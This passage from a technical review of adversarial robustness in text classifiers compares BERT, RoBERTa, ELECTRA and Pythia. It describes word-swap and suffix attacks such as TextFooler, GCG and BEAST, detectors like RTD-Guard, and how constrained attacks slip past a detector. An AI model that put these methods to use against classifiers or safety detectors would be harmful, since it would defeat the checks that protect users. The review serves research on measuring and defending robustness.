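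The table also shows that, on tasks the models had learned, BERT was on average easier to attack than RoBERTa or GPT-2 in both conditions and at both sizes up to 355 million parameters. RoBERTa and GPT-2 had similar rates, although their attention patterns differ. Both use a byte-level tokenizer and were pretrained on web text, so these averages fit the data or tokenizer explanation better than the attention pattern explanation. The evidence is weak because the ranking depends on the dataset. On gender bias, for example, RoBERTa was about 2 to 3 points more vulnerable than BERT at both sizes after direct fine-tuning.

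For BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Base, adding the extra dataset changed the attack success rate by more than the 5 points that separated the models after direct fine-tuning. Comparing a directly tuned BERT with a transferred RoBERTa would therefore show BERT to be slightly more robust, while reversing the training histories would put RoBERTa ahead by more than 11 points. Downloaded classifiers may easily differ in training history without anyone noticing.

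### Predicting robustness from the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data may also affect robustness. Dang, Le and Le (2024), in *A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation between Training Data*, tried to predict a model's attack success rate from the properties of its fine-tuning set alone. They drew small training sets from nine public text collections, including news items, product reviews, banking questions and tweets. They fine-tuned a model once on each set and averaged the success rates of four attacks against it: TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, which alters letters. This gave them 500 examples to train and test a predictor.

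They described each fine-tuning set by 13 features:

- Five features measure how the texts are arranged in space after a separate network has turned each into a vector of 512 numbers. They include the average distance between classes, the number of clusters and three indices of how well groups separate.
- Three features concern the labels: the number of classes and two measures of how unevenly the texts are spread over them.
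- One feature is the error rate of a small network that reads the texts letter by letter.
- Four features count tokens: the average, shortest and longest text length, and the number of unique tokens.

Fisher's discriminant ratio, one of the most influential features, compares the spread between classes with the spread inside them. If class $k$ has $N_k$ texts with average vector $m_k$, and $m$ is the average of all texts, then

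$$\text{FR} = \frac{\sum_k N_k \lVert m_k - m \rVert^2}{\sum_k \sum_{x \in k} \lVert x - m_k \rVert^2}$$

In an invented example with one number per text, the negative reviews lie at 0 and 2 and the positive ones at 8 and 10. The class averages are 1 and 9 and the overall average is 5, so the ratio is 64/4 = 16. If the positive reviews lie at 2 and 4 instead, the ratio is 4/4 = 1, because both classes now have a review at 2.

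A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, estimated the success rate from the 13 features. The table shows its average error in percentage points for five models. Dang and colleagues focused on BERT and RoBERTa and added the others, including Facebook AI's encoder-decoder BART, as a check.

| Model | New samples from familiar collections | Collections absent from training |
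|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| RoBERTa | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| ELECTRA | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| GPT-2 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| BART | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The familiar collections are an easy test because all samples from one collection share the same test texts, so a predictor that only recognises the collection will do well. The results in the other column are more impressive, although some collections, such as Amazon and Yelp reviews, resemble each other closely. The errors measure how predictable each model's robustness is, so ELECTRA's 3.9 points don't show whether it is harder to attack than BERT.

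Fine-tuning sets with well-separated classes produced more vulnerable models. This fits the fine-tuning explanation that a model relies on a few words when they are enough to separate the classes. Sets with more unique tokens produced more robust models, perhaps because the model had to learn from a wider vocabulary.

Dang and colleagues explain some of these patterns inconsistently. They report that robustness is lower when there are more classes and attribute this to overlap between the classes, but they also report that robustness is higher when classes overlap. Either correlation could be real even if the explanation is wrong.

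Some of the overlap is also artificial. To vary the number of classes, the researchers merged labels in two of the collections, for instance combining emojis 1 to 5 into one class and 6 to 10 into another. Such classes have no clear meaning, so a model may learn little from them and predict the same class for most texts, which would make overlapping classes seem to protect against attacks. The paper doesn't report accuracy on unperturbed text, which would show whether this happened.

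The predictor's accuracy also allows a rough estimate of how much robustness varied from one fine-tuning set to another. The statistic $R^2$ is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the success rates, so

$$\text{standard deviation} \approx \frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sqrt{1 - R^2}}$$

where RMSE is the square root of the mean squared error. For BERT on familiar collections, the RMSE was 0.055 and $R^2$ was 0.904, which gives $0.055/\sqrt{0.096} \approx 0.18$. The success rate against the same pretrained BERT therefore varied with a standard deviation of about 18 points, and RoBERTa's figures give a similar result. The test texts changed along with the training data, so not all of this variation comes from fine-tuning. It is still large compared with the gap of about 7 points between BERT and RoBERTa under TextFooler in Nguyen and Luu's test on news topics.

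Another test by Dang and colleagues limits how large the average gap between model families could be. They trained the predictor on three of BERT, RoBERTa and their compressed versions, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa, then used it to predict the attack success rate for the fourth. The average absolute error was 4.5 points for BERT and 5.2 for RoBERTa. The predictor therefore cannot have overestimated the success rate of attacks on RoBERTa by more than 5.2 points on average, as it would have if RoBERTa were much more robust than the other models fine-tuned on the same data. This is not quite a comparison of RoBERTa with BERT, because DistilRoBERTa was among the training models and may share RoBERTa's strengths.

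### Variation between fine-tuning runs

The random seed used in fine-tuning determines the starting weights of the new classification layer and the order of the training examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-Base 100 times on MNLI, changing only the seed. Clean accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the test examples on average.

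The models differed far more on HANS, which tests whether a model judges sentence pairs by shared words instead of grammar. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but a model that only checks for matching words will predict that it does. On examples of this kind, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. HANS sentences are not adversarial perturbations, because they are new rather than altered versions of existing ones. Still, the result shows that models with nearly identical clean accuracy can behave very differently on unusual inputs.

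But the 100 models were reasonably consistent on five of the six main HANS categories. They differed greatly only on the sixth, where the words matched but the conclusion was false. Training on MNLI probably does little to favor grammar over word matching in such cases. The random seed may similarly affect robustness to attack if a model can fit the fine-tuning data by relying on either one predictive word or several.

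Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2021), in *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?*, came closer to testing perturbations. They fine-tuned ALBERT-Large on SST-2 with ten seeds and gave each model 18 short tests. Several tests altered existing reviews, for example by changing names, replacing neutral words or adding phrases. Their main analysis left out one outlier seed, which had a clean accuracy of 90.8%, while the other nine ranged from 94.2% to 95.1%.

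Error rates varied little among the nine remaining models on most tests, including most of the altered reviews. They varied most on sentences that negate something positive with neutral words in between. Simple changes like those made to the reviews therefore seem to produce much less variation between seeds than HANS does.

Models with similar error rates often failed on different sentences. Khurana and colleagues divided the number of errors that two models shared by the number that at least one of them made, and this ratio was low on most tests. For example, if two models make 20 errors each and share 8 of them, the ratio is 8/32, or 0.25. Models with similar error rates on these tests could therefore still differ under an adaptive attack.

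Neither study ran an attack that searches for weaknesses, so they do not directly measure the variation that matters for comparing model families, but they do give a sense of its possible range. A hundred draws from a normal distribution typically span about five standard deviations, which puts the standard deviation between McCoy and colleagues' runs at about 0.24 points on clean MNLI and about 13 points on the doctor-and-lawyer examples. The standard deviation of success rates under TextFooler could fall anywhere between these values, or possibly outside them.

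If the success rate has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between seeds and a researcher averages $k$ runs of each of two models, a gap is unlikely to be chance only when it exceeds about

$$1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{2/k}$$

With one run per model, a gap between two models is convincing on its own only if it exceeds 2.8 times $\sigma$, the standard deviation across runs. RoBERTa's 7-point lead over BERT on news topics would therefore be convincing only if $\sigma$ were below about 2.5 points. If $\sigma$ is 3 points, the gap must exceed 8.3 points with one run of each model, or 2.6 points with ten runs of each.

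## Experiments that isolate the pretraining objective

The claim that replaced-token detection protects ELECTRA combines three ideas that need separate evidence. The first is that a pretrained discriminator is good at spotting the words an attacker has changed, for which there is good evidence. The second is that training a classifier to spot changed words makes it more robust, for which there is some evidence. The third, which the claim about ELECTRA requires, is that a model trained on this task only during pretraining is still more robust after ordinary fine-tuning. The evidence for the first two ideas does not show this.

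### Spotting adversarial words

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, placed the released ELECTRA-Large discriminator in front of BERT classifiers to catch adversarial texts. They did not train it further, so it kept the output layer that fine-tuning normally discards. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The discriminator gives each token in the text a probability of being a replacement.
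2. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. It submits both the original text $x$ and the masked text $x^m$ to the classifier.
4. It measures how far the classifier's confidence in its original answer $c$ has moved, and flags the text if the square of this change exceeds a threshold:

$$\big(f_c(x) - f_c(x^m)\big)^2 > \tau$$

The default threshold of 0.09 corresponds to a change of 0.3 in confidence. In one example, an attacker changed "fraud squad chief" in a technology story to "hoax battalion leiter", and BERT classified the story as world news with 54% confidence. The discriminator picked out all three substitutes and one unaltered word. When these four words were masked, BERT was 96% confident that the story was about technology, so its confidence in world news fell by at least 0.5.

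Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on news items, film reviews and business reviews that TextFooler, a stricter version of TextFooler, PWWS or BAE had altered. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of clean texts, RTD-Guard caught between 96.3% and 100% of the adversarial texts. A detector that used only GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, caught between 14% and 70%.

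But much of RTD-Guard's success comes from masking words and checking the classifier's confidence, which doesn't require ELECTRA. GradMask, an older method, does the same, but uses the classifier's gradients to choose one or two words to mask. It caught between 90.6% and 100% of the same texts. Choosing the words with ELECTRA raised this by 0 to 7.5 points and, unlike GradMask, required no access to the classifier's internals. A more informative comparison would be with a version that masks the words to which BERT's masked language model assigns the lowest probability. Without that comparison, the results don't show that replaced-token detection is better than masked language modelling for finding changed words.

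The results are also a rough test of whether ELECTRA is best at spotting the kind of replacement it saw in pretraining. BAE's substitutes come from a masked language model, like the replacements in ELECTRA's pretraining, while TextFooler's do not. The table shows the percentage of adversarial texts that RTD-Guard detected with the 14-million-parameter and 335-million-parameter discriminators.

| Dataset | TextFooler: Small / Large | BAE: Small / Large |
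|---|---|---|
| News topics | 96.1 / 97.5 | 90.9 / 98.1 |
| Film reviews | 97.5 / 98.5 | 94.4 / 98.0 |
| Business reviews | 98.5 / 99.1 | 97.3 / 98.9 |

The small discriminator did worse against BAE than against the other attack on all three datasets, and the large one did about equally well against both. Training on a generator's output therefore gave no visible advantage against BAE. The words BAE takes from BERT may fit the sentence better and be harder to detect.

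RTD-Guard fails partly because it always masks five tokens. In a sports story with eleven substituted words, it masked five and missed six, including "decorating" in place of "medal", although masking five was enough to restore the right label. In another story, it wasted two masks on the remains of a badly formatted apostrophe. The false alarms would also matter in practice. If 100 of 10,000 texts are adversarial, a detector that catches 98 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the clean texts will flag 1,088 texts, of which only 9% are attacks.

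More seriously, the attackers in these tests were trying to fool only BERT. An attacker who knew about the discriminator could discard any substitute it flagged. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, tested this kind of restriction with a different detector. They fine-tuned BERT-Base to distinguish whole adversarial texts from normal ones, using examples from four attacks. On balanced test sets for three attacks not used in training, the detector was right about 84% to 96% of the time.

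They then required each attack to find a text that fooled the classifier and that the detector rated as more likely normal than adversarial. Across four datasets, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 61–87% to 36–45%, and BERT-Attack's fell from 85–90% to 12–21%. Detection therefore blocked most of the BERT-Attack changes that had worked, but TextFooler still found an undetected change for more than a third of the texts BERT had classified correctly.

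This detector had no replaced-token pretraining, so the ability to recognise adversarial text is not unique to ELECTRA. However, ELECTRA can recognise such text without training on adversarial examples. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that a BERT detector trained to detect TextFooler attacks was only 74.6% accurate after training on 100 adversarial examples and kept improving noticeably up to about 4,000.

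Both detectors may also be responding to bad writing. Human raters judged very few of BAE's and TextFooler's substitutions to be valid, and a phrase like "hoax battalion leiter" would confuse a human reader too. A discriminator that detects such phrases may not detect a good synonym.

### Training a classifier to detect changed words

Zhao and Mao (2023), in *Generative Adversarial Training with Perturbed Token Detection for Model Robustness*, added perturbed-token detection to fine-tuning. They started from DeBERTaV3-Large, already pretrained with replaced-token detection, and kept both its generator and discriminator. Their method, GenerAT, trains the discriminator as a classifier and uses the generator to produce altered texts for it.

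For each training text, GenerAT first computes how the classifier's loss $J$ changes with the word vectors, then moves the vectors a small step in the direction that increases the loss:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

The generator shares these word vectors, so the step also influences which words it proposes. GenerAT masks random words, and the generator fills the gaps, which might turn "I enjoy this funny film" into "I like this funny movie". This produces real words, whereas most adversarial training for text only shifts the vectors and may create inputs that don't match any sequence of words.

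The classifier then trains on three losses at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + 1.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{detect}} + 4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistent}}$$

The task loss trains the model to predict the right label for the clean text. The detection loss is the one from ELECTRA's pretraining, applied to the altered text. The consistency loss penalises different predictions for the clean text and its altered version. If $p$ and $\hat{p}$ are the two sets of label probabilities, the consistency loss is $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \hat{p}) + D_{\text{KL}}(\hat{p} \,\|\, p)$, where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. If the probability of "positive" is 0.9 for the clean text and 0.6 for the altered one, this loss is about 0.54.

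GenerAT scored 80.1 on the development set of AdvGLUE, against 70.1 for ChatGPT and 45.7 for the best defence built on BERT-Large. DeBERTaV3-Large scored 66.9 with ordinary fine-tuning, so most of GenerAT's lead over the BERT defence does not come from its training method. The ablations, in which Zhao and Mao removed parts of the method, are therefore more informative. The table gives AdvGLUE accuracy in percent.

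| Fine-tuning of DeBERTaV3-Large | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2 | 69.3 | 64.2 | 63.2 | 79.0 | 66.9 |
| With gradient-guided replacements and consistency | 62.1 | 75.6 | 68.5 | 65.5 | 83.9 | 71.1 |
| With detection | 65.4 | 78.2 | 71.9 | 67.8 | 85.2 | 73.7 |
| With both | 69.6 | 89.7 | 78.5 | 73.6 | 88.9 | 80.1 |

Detection alone raised the average by 6.8 points. In that version, the replacements presumably came from the generator without guidance from the gradients, so the task was nearly the same as DeBERTaV3's pretraining task, applied to the fine-tuning texts. If pretraining had already given the classifier the full benefit of this task, repeating it should have made little difference. The gain suggests that ordinary fine-tuning either loses much of that benefit or never uses it.

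The result also weakens the objection that learning to detect replaced words makes a classifier fragile. In the full method, the detection loss trains the network to represent altered words differently, while the consistency loss trains it to give the same label anyway. Adding detection to the version with consistency raised accuracy by 9 points, so the two goals are compatible. The objection may still apply to ELECTRA, whose pretraining rewards detection but not consistency.

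The size of these gains is uncertain. AdvGLUE's development set is small, with only 78 items for QQP and 81 for RTE, so sampling alone gives each average in the table a standard error of about 2 points. The 6.8-point gain from detection is probably real, but the 2.6-point gap between the two middle rows could easily be due to chance. Zhao and Mao also chose the weights of the two extra losses from 40 combinations, apparently using AdvGLUE's RTE items, which would favour the full method.

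The ablations also don't test restoring the replaced words instead of detecting them. Any extra task on corrupted text, including masked language modelling, might help a classifier in the same way.

GenerAT also did well under an adaptive attack, TextFooler, keeping 75.6% accuracy on long film reviews and 44.0% on news topics. But the study does not report results for an ordinarily fine-tuned DeBERTaV3 under the same attack, so it is unknown how much of this robustness comes from detection. Its figures for other models come from earlier papers, whose attacks may have had different limits. For example, it lists 25.2% accuracy for RoBERTa on film reviews, where Nguyen and Luu measured 1.0%.

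### Pretraining followed by ordinary fine-tuning

Zhao and Mao chose DeBERTaV3 because they expected models pretrained as discriminators to have more robust representations. They argue that such models learn to distinguish similar words, but they don't test a masked-language-modelling version of the same network. Their DeBERTaV3-Large scored 66.9 on the AdvGLUE development set, while the original DeBERTa-Large scored 60.9 on the test set. This difference can't be attributed to the pretraining objective alone, because the scores come from different evaluation sets and the models differ in other ways too.

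Wang and colleagues compare BERT and ELECTRA more directly, using the base versions of both along with RoBERTa. They ran three adaptive attacks on short film reviews, with and without requiring the altered text to get past their detector. Their definition of attack success rate is loosely worded, but their figures for BERT match the share of initially correct predictions that the attack overturned. The table gives this rate in percent, first without the detector and then with it.

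| Attack | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (letters) | 82.3 / 8.9 | 83.7 / 11.4 | 79.5 / 8.0 |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 80.4 / 39.8 | 67.2 / 36.9 | 63.6 / 34.6 |
| BERT-Attack (BERT's suggestions) | 84.7 / 15.4 | 73.5 / 17.6 | 70.6 / 14.4 |

ELECTRA had the lowest attack success rate in every comparison. Without the detector, its rate was 16.8 points lower than BERT's under TextFooler and 14.1 lower under BERT-Attack, but only 2.8 lower under DeepWordBug. We would expect this pattern if pretraining on replaced words protects a model mainly against word swaps. These results are also better evidence than Qin and colleagues' two ELECTRA pairs, because they compare how vulnerable the models are.

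The results for RoBERTa make this explanation much less convincing. RoBERTa has no replaced-token pretraining, yet it beat BERT by 13.2 points under TextFooler and 11.2 under BERT-Attack, and did slightly worse than BERT under DeepWordBug. Masked language modelling with more data and longer training can therefore produce most of ELECTRA's advantage on word swaps, and the released ELECTRA-Base had both. ELECTRA's lead over RoBERTa was 3.6 points under TextFooler, 2.9 under BERT-Attack and 4.2 under DeepWordBug, so it was no larger on word swaps than on letter changes. Gaps of this size could also be due to chance, since there were about 1,000 test reviews and apparently one fine-tuning run per model.

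ELECTRA's lead over BERT shrank to 5.2 points under TextFooler and 1.0 under BERT-Attack when the altered texts had to get past the detector. Much of its advantage may therefore be on unnatural texts, which are the least likely to be valid adversarial examples. But Wang and colleagues trained the detector on attacks against BERT, so it may have blocked those better than attacks against ELECTRA, which would make BERT look more robust than it is.

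Clark and colleagues came much closer to isolating the objective. Besides the matched base-sized pair, they trained a BERT and an ELECTRA with 14 million parameters each, using the same data, settings and amount of computation. ELECTRA-Small scored 79.9 on GLUE and BERT-Small 75.1, based on accuracy and related measures on unaltered text. They did not test robustness to attack, and a model that learns more from the same computation isn't necessarily harder to fool.

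Wu and colleagues ran a matched experiment that did measure robustness, although their method, CreAT, involves no token detection. CreAT makes small changes to word vectors, chosen to harm both the model's prediction and its internal representation of the text. If $h(x)$ is the encoder's output and $D$ measures the error in the prediction, the change is

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \leq \epsilon}\; D\big(y, f(x+\delta)\big) - \tau \cos\big(h(x), h(x+\delta)\big)$$

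where $\tau$ here sets the weight of the second term. Maximising this expression pushes the prediction away from the right answer and makes the two representations less alike. The model then trains on both the original and the altered vectors. CreAT thus teaches a network to do its task despite a disturbance, whereas replaced-token detection teaches it to report one.

One experiment continued BERT-Base's pretraining for 100,000 steps on web text, once with plain masked language modelling and once with CreAT added. Both models were then fine-tuned in the ordinary way, and their scores were averaged over five runs. On AdvGLUE's development set, the original BERT scored 35.4, the model with more masked language modelling scored 36.4, and the model with CreAT scored 39.1. The two continued models shared their architecture, starting weights, tokenizer, text and number of steps, so the 2.7-point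 difference between them comes from the change in training, although CreAT used more computation per step.

A change to pretraining can therefore improve robustness even after ordinary fine-tuning. However, the effect was small and uneven. Half of the average gain came from one of the six scores, MNLI on familiar genres, which rose from 27.6 to 36.0, while RTE fell slightly. Some of the improvement could also arise because AdvGLUE selects examples that fool BERT.

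The same approach could test replaced-token detection. Clark and colleagues tried a suitable procedure as an alternative way to train ELECTRA. They trained a masked language model, copied its weights into a discriminator, and then trained the discriminator to detect replacements. Clean accuracy on downstream tasks rose noticeably after the switch. A researcher could make two copies of one BERT model, continue masked language modelling in one and switch the other to detection, then fine-tune and attack both. Their shared pretraining might reduce the difference between them, so a null result would be less informative than one from models trained separately from the start.

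### A test that would separate the explanations

A stronger experiment would pretrain five networks from scratch on the same text, with the same architecture and tokenizer, each with a different one of the five objectives that Clark and colleagues compared on GLUE. *Masked* is BERT's objective and *Detect all* is ELECTRA's. The three intermediate versions are *Restore 15%*, *Detect 15%* and *Restore all*. Their names give the task and the share of positions that the model learns from.

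All except *Masked* read texts with generator samples in them, and together these four separate the effect of detecting words from the effect of learning at every position. If $S$ is the attack success rate, the average effect of detecting replacements instead of restoring the original words is

$$\frac{(S_{\text{detect 15\%}} - S_{\text{restore 15\%}}) + (S_{\text{detect all}} - S_{\text{restore all}})}{2}$$

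A negative value means detection makes the model harder to attack. If robustness follows the same pattern as clean GLUE scores, detection will have a smaller effect than learning at every position. The all-position comparison is slightly confounded because *Restore all* includes a mechanism that determines whether to copy each input word, which is similar to detecting replacements.

The experiment is feasible at 14 million parameters. ELECTRA-Small took four days to train on one 2017-model GPU, so five pretraining runs of each objective would take about 100 GPU-days. The main comparisons would then need to be repeated at base size, in case small networks behave differently.

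Several pretraining runs matter because two networks with the same objective may differ in robustness by chance. Suppose the success rate has a standard deviation of $\sigma_p$ between pretraining runs and $\sigma_f$ between fine-tuning runs of one pretrained network. With $P$ pretraining runs per objective and $F$ fine-tuning runs of each, a gap between two objectives is unlikely to be chance only if it exceeds about

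$$1.96\sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma_p^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{PF}\right)}$$

If $\sigma_p$ is 2 points and $\sigma_f$ is 3, five pretraining runs per objective with ten fine-tuning runs each would make a gap of 2.7 points between objectives convincing. Fine-tuning a single pretrained network 50 times per objective would require a gap of 5.7 points, although both designs produce 50 classifiers per objective. The choice of test texts also adds some uncertainty, so every classifier should be tested on the same set of at least 1,000 texts.

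Researchers should test each classifier with TextFooler, DeepWordBug for letter changes, and an attack that takes its substitutes from a masked language model that is not part of the experiment, such as RoBERTa. Each attack should have the same query budget for every model and compare each altered text with the original. The researchers should report results at several similarity thresholds and have people check a sample of the successful attacks against each model.

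ELECTRA usually has higher clean accuracy than BERT, so robustness comparisons should control for it. After an eighth of its training, ELECTRA-Small scored 76.0 on GLUE, close to the fully trained BERT-Small's 75.1. Attacking both this early version and the final ELECTRA-Small would show whether any robustness advantage over BERT-Small remains when the two objectives give similar clean accuracy.

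The table shows the results that each explanation predicts. "Better" means a lower attack success rate.

| Explanation | Word swaps | Letter changes |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with wrong words helps | All four models that read generator samples are better than *Masked* | Little difference |
| Detecting replacements helps | *Detect* models are better than *Restore* models | Little difference |
| Sensitivity to replacements hurts | *Detect* models are worse than *Restore* models | Little difference |
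| Learning at every position helps | *All* models are better than *15%* models | Same advantage as on word swaps |
| Pretraining data explains ELECTRA's lead | All five are equal, but the released ELECTRA-Base is better than a matched one | Same, mainly on common misspellings |
| Fine-tuning variation explains it | No stable ranking across runs | No stable ranking across runs |

A further experiment could compare models pretrained with different generators. Clark and colleagues tried generators of several sizes, including one that picked words only by their frequency in the training text. Most of its replacements make no sense in context, while a larger generator produces plausible ones. If practice with plausible substitutes protects a classifier, robustness to synonym swaps should increase with generator quality, at least until the pretraining task becomes too hard to learn from.

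The effect of the pretraining objective is harder to isolate when models also have different architectures. For example, ModernBERT, a newer encoder trained by masked language modelling, differs from DeBERTaV3 in its layers and attention as well as its objective. Even if both were trained on the same text, a difference in robustness could come from any of these.

Testing why BERT and GPT-2 differ in robustness requires another set of models. The Ettin family pairs encoders with decoders of the same size, architecture and training data, at sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Attacking both models in a pair would rule out data, tokenizer and size as explanations for a gap in robustness. The two models would still differ in both attention pattern and objective, but checking whether the gap varies with the position of the altered word could help separate their effects.

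## Experiments on model size and pretraining data

Researchers could use Pythia, a family of left-to-right language models, to isolate the effect of model size, just as they could use the Ettin pairs to isolate the effect of the attention pattern. *Pythia* (2023) reports that all the models have a consistent architecture and were trained on the same data in the same order.

Pythia has models in ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, which makes it more useful for studying the effect of size than a comparison of BERT-Base, BERT-Large and GPT-2 XL. Those three models differ in size, but GPT-2 also differs from BERT in many other ways. BERT-Base and BERT-Large have fewer other differences, but two models are too few to show a trend.

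The Pythia models were all trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the number of tokens per parameter still falls with size, from over 20,000 for the smallest model to 25 for the largest. Experiments on Pythia therefore show what happens when model size increases without more training text.

### Models, tasks and attacks in the scaling study

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, fine-tuned all ten Pythia models as classifiers. They replaced each model's output layer with a smaller classification layer, so the resulting models had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. They also used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 models isolate the effect of size less well, because they estimate that the smallest was trained on 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on 10.5 trillion.

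Each classifier trained for three passes over 20,000 examples of one task. There were six tasks, though Qwen2.5 took only the first four:

- *Spam* and *IMDB* ask whether an email is spam and whether a film review is positive.
- *Helpful* and *Harmless* ask which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful or more harmless.
- *Password Match* asks whether two strings are identical, and *Word Length* asks which of two words is longer.

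Even the smallest Pythia model did well on most tasks before any attack, with at least 98.0% accuracy on Spam and 86.1% on IMDB. Helpful and Harmless were much harder, and no model reached 75% on either. Some runs of the smallest Pythia model reached only 60.9% on Helpful and 59.4% on Harmless, so attacks on these two tasks mostly tested models that could barely do them even without an attack.

The study used three attacks, each of which adds tokens to the end of the text:

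- *RandomToken* adds ten random tokens and keeps drawing new sets until the model errs or the budget runs out.
- *GCG* (greedy coordinate gradient) starts with ten arbitrary tokens. At each step it uses the model's gradients to find promising replacements for single tokens, tries a batch of them and keeps the best.
- *BEAST* builds a suffix of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the seven most damaging partial suffixes at each step.

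Howe and colleagues measured attack success rate in the usual way and ran at least three random seeds for each classifier. With a fixed number of GCG steps, the median success rate on IMDB fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to under 20% against the largest. Model size made no visible difference on Word Length. The success rate on Spam was higher against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million.

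On the Spam task, robustness fell when model size increased more than fiftyfold. BERT-Large is only three times the size of BERT-Base, so a test of those two models could easily find the larger one less robust too, even if robustness generally improves with size.

### Attack compute and the slopes

An attack's success rate depends on how long the attacker searches, so Howe and colleagues also varied the attacker's compute. They expressed it as a share of the compute used to pretrain the attacked model. For a model with $N$ parameters, processing one token takes about $2N$ operations, and computing gradients takes another $4N$. Pretraining on 300 billion tokens therefore takes about $6N \times 3 \times 10^{11} = 1.8 \times 10^{12} N$ operations.

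A GCG step computes gradients once and then tries 128 candidate suffixes. On a text of 200 tokens, its share of pretraining compute is roughly

$$\frac{(6N + 128 \times 2N) \times 200}{1.8 \times 10^{12} N} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-8}$$

The model's size $N$ cancels out when the attacker's compute is measured as a share of pretraining compute, so for Pythia the same share gives the attacker the same number of steps at every size. Each step takes about 1,500 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest, but that extra compute doesn't count as robustness under this measure.

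If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ the attacker's share of compute, the study fits a straight line to

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a \log_{10}\kappa + b$$

The left-hand side is the log odds of success, and the slope $a$ measures how much the attacker gains from more compute. Multiplying the compute by ten multiplies the odds by $10^a$.

In the plot for GCG against Pythia on Spam, an attacker with a millionth of pretraining compute, or about 34 steps on a 200-token email, succeeded about 50% of the time. Those are odds of 1 to 1, so the line is at height 0. The paper shows its slopes only as points on a graph, so the two slopes used here are invented. If the line rose by 1 for each tenfold increase in compute, 340 steps would give odds of 10 to 1, a success rate of 91%. If it rose by only 0.5, the odds would be 3.2 to 1 and the success rate 76%.

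A shallow slope doesn't make a model robust at every budget. Suppose model A has a slope of 1 and reaches 50% at $\kappa = 10^{-6}$, while model B has a slope of 0.5 but reaches 50% at $10^{-7}$. Extra compute helps the attacker less against B, but B is easier to attack than A at budgets below $10^{-5}$, where the lines cross.

The table shows how the slope changed as Pythia grew. "Harder" means that it generally became shallower, so added compute bought the attacker less.

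| Attack | Spam | IMDB | Helpful | Harmless | Password Match | Word Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Harder | Harder | Harder | Harder | Little change | Little change |
| RandomToken | Harder | Harder | Harder | Harder | Harder | Easier |
| BEAST | Easier | Not reported | Not reported | Harder | Not reported | Not reported |

Under GCG, size helped on the four tasks involving ordinary language and hardly mattered on the two that compare strings. Perhaps larger models' better knowledge of language gives them more evidence to weigh against a strange suffix but helps little with checking a password. Results under the other attacks don't follow this pattern. Under BEAST on Spam, larger models had steeper slopes in both Qwen2.5 and Pythia, so the benefit of size depends on the attack as well as the task. This is compatible with the theory linking size to smoothness, in which size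 permits a smooth fit but doesn't guarantee one.

More recent results on other kinds of model are also mixed. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested attacks on reward models, which score the quality of a chatbot's answers, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, but attacks that inserted sentences succeeded more often as size increased. The two smaller models were based on Llama 3.2 and the largest on Llama 3.1, so size was not the only difference between them.

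### What adversarial training changed

Adversarial training means adding attacked texts with their correct labels to the training data. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training texts, added the results to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the clean data. They made the attack stronger from round to round because the classifier soon learned to resist a weak one.

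Five rounds of adversarial training lowered the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds lowered it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text stayed the same or improved. On Spam, adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute reduced the success rate of an attacker with a millionth of pretraining compute from 50% to less than 10%.

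Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds but used more compute overall, because each round required more. Those that began with an advantage kept it but did not increase it. Size also made the trend more regular, as it did in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025), a study of document-search models. In that study, robustness to attack showed no clear trend with size in ordinary models, but followed a smooth curve in adversarially trained ones.

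To compare attacker and defender, Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate on a single input. If $K_{\text{attack}}$ is this amount and $K_{\text{defence}}$ is the compute spent on adversarial training, the relation is roughly

$$K_{\text{attack}} \propto K_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}$$

The exponent $s$ was below 1 at every size, so the attacker gained when both sides doubled their compute. With a hypothetical $s$ of 0.7, if the defender doubled its compute, the attacker would need only 1.6 times as much as before. But the whole line shifted in the defender's favour as model size increased. If this continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it, though this extrapolates beyond every model tested.

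Training against GCG also protected models of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker attack. But when the attacker put its tokens nine-tenths of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected, although the researchers ran that test with only one seed.

### How far added tokens resemble typos and synonyms

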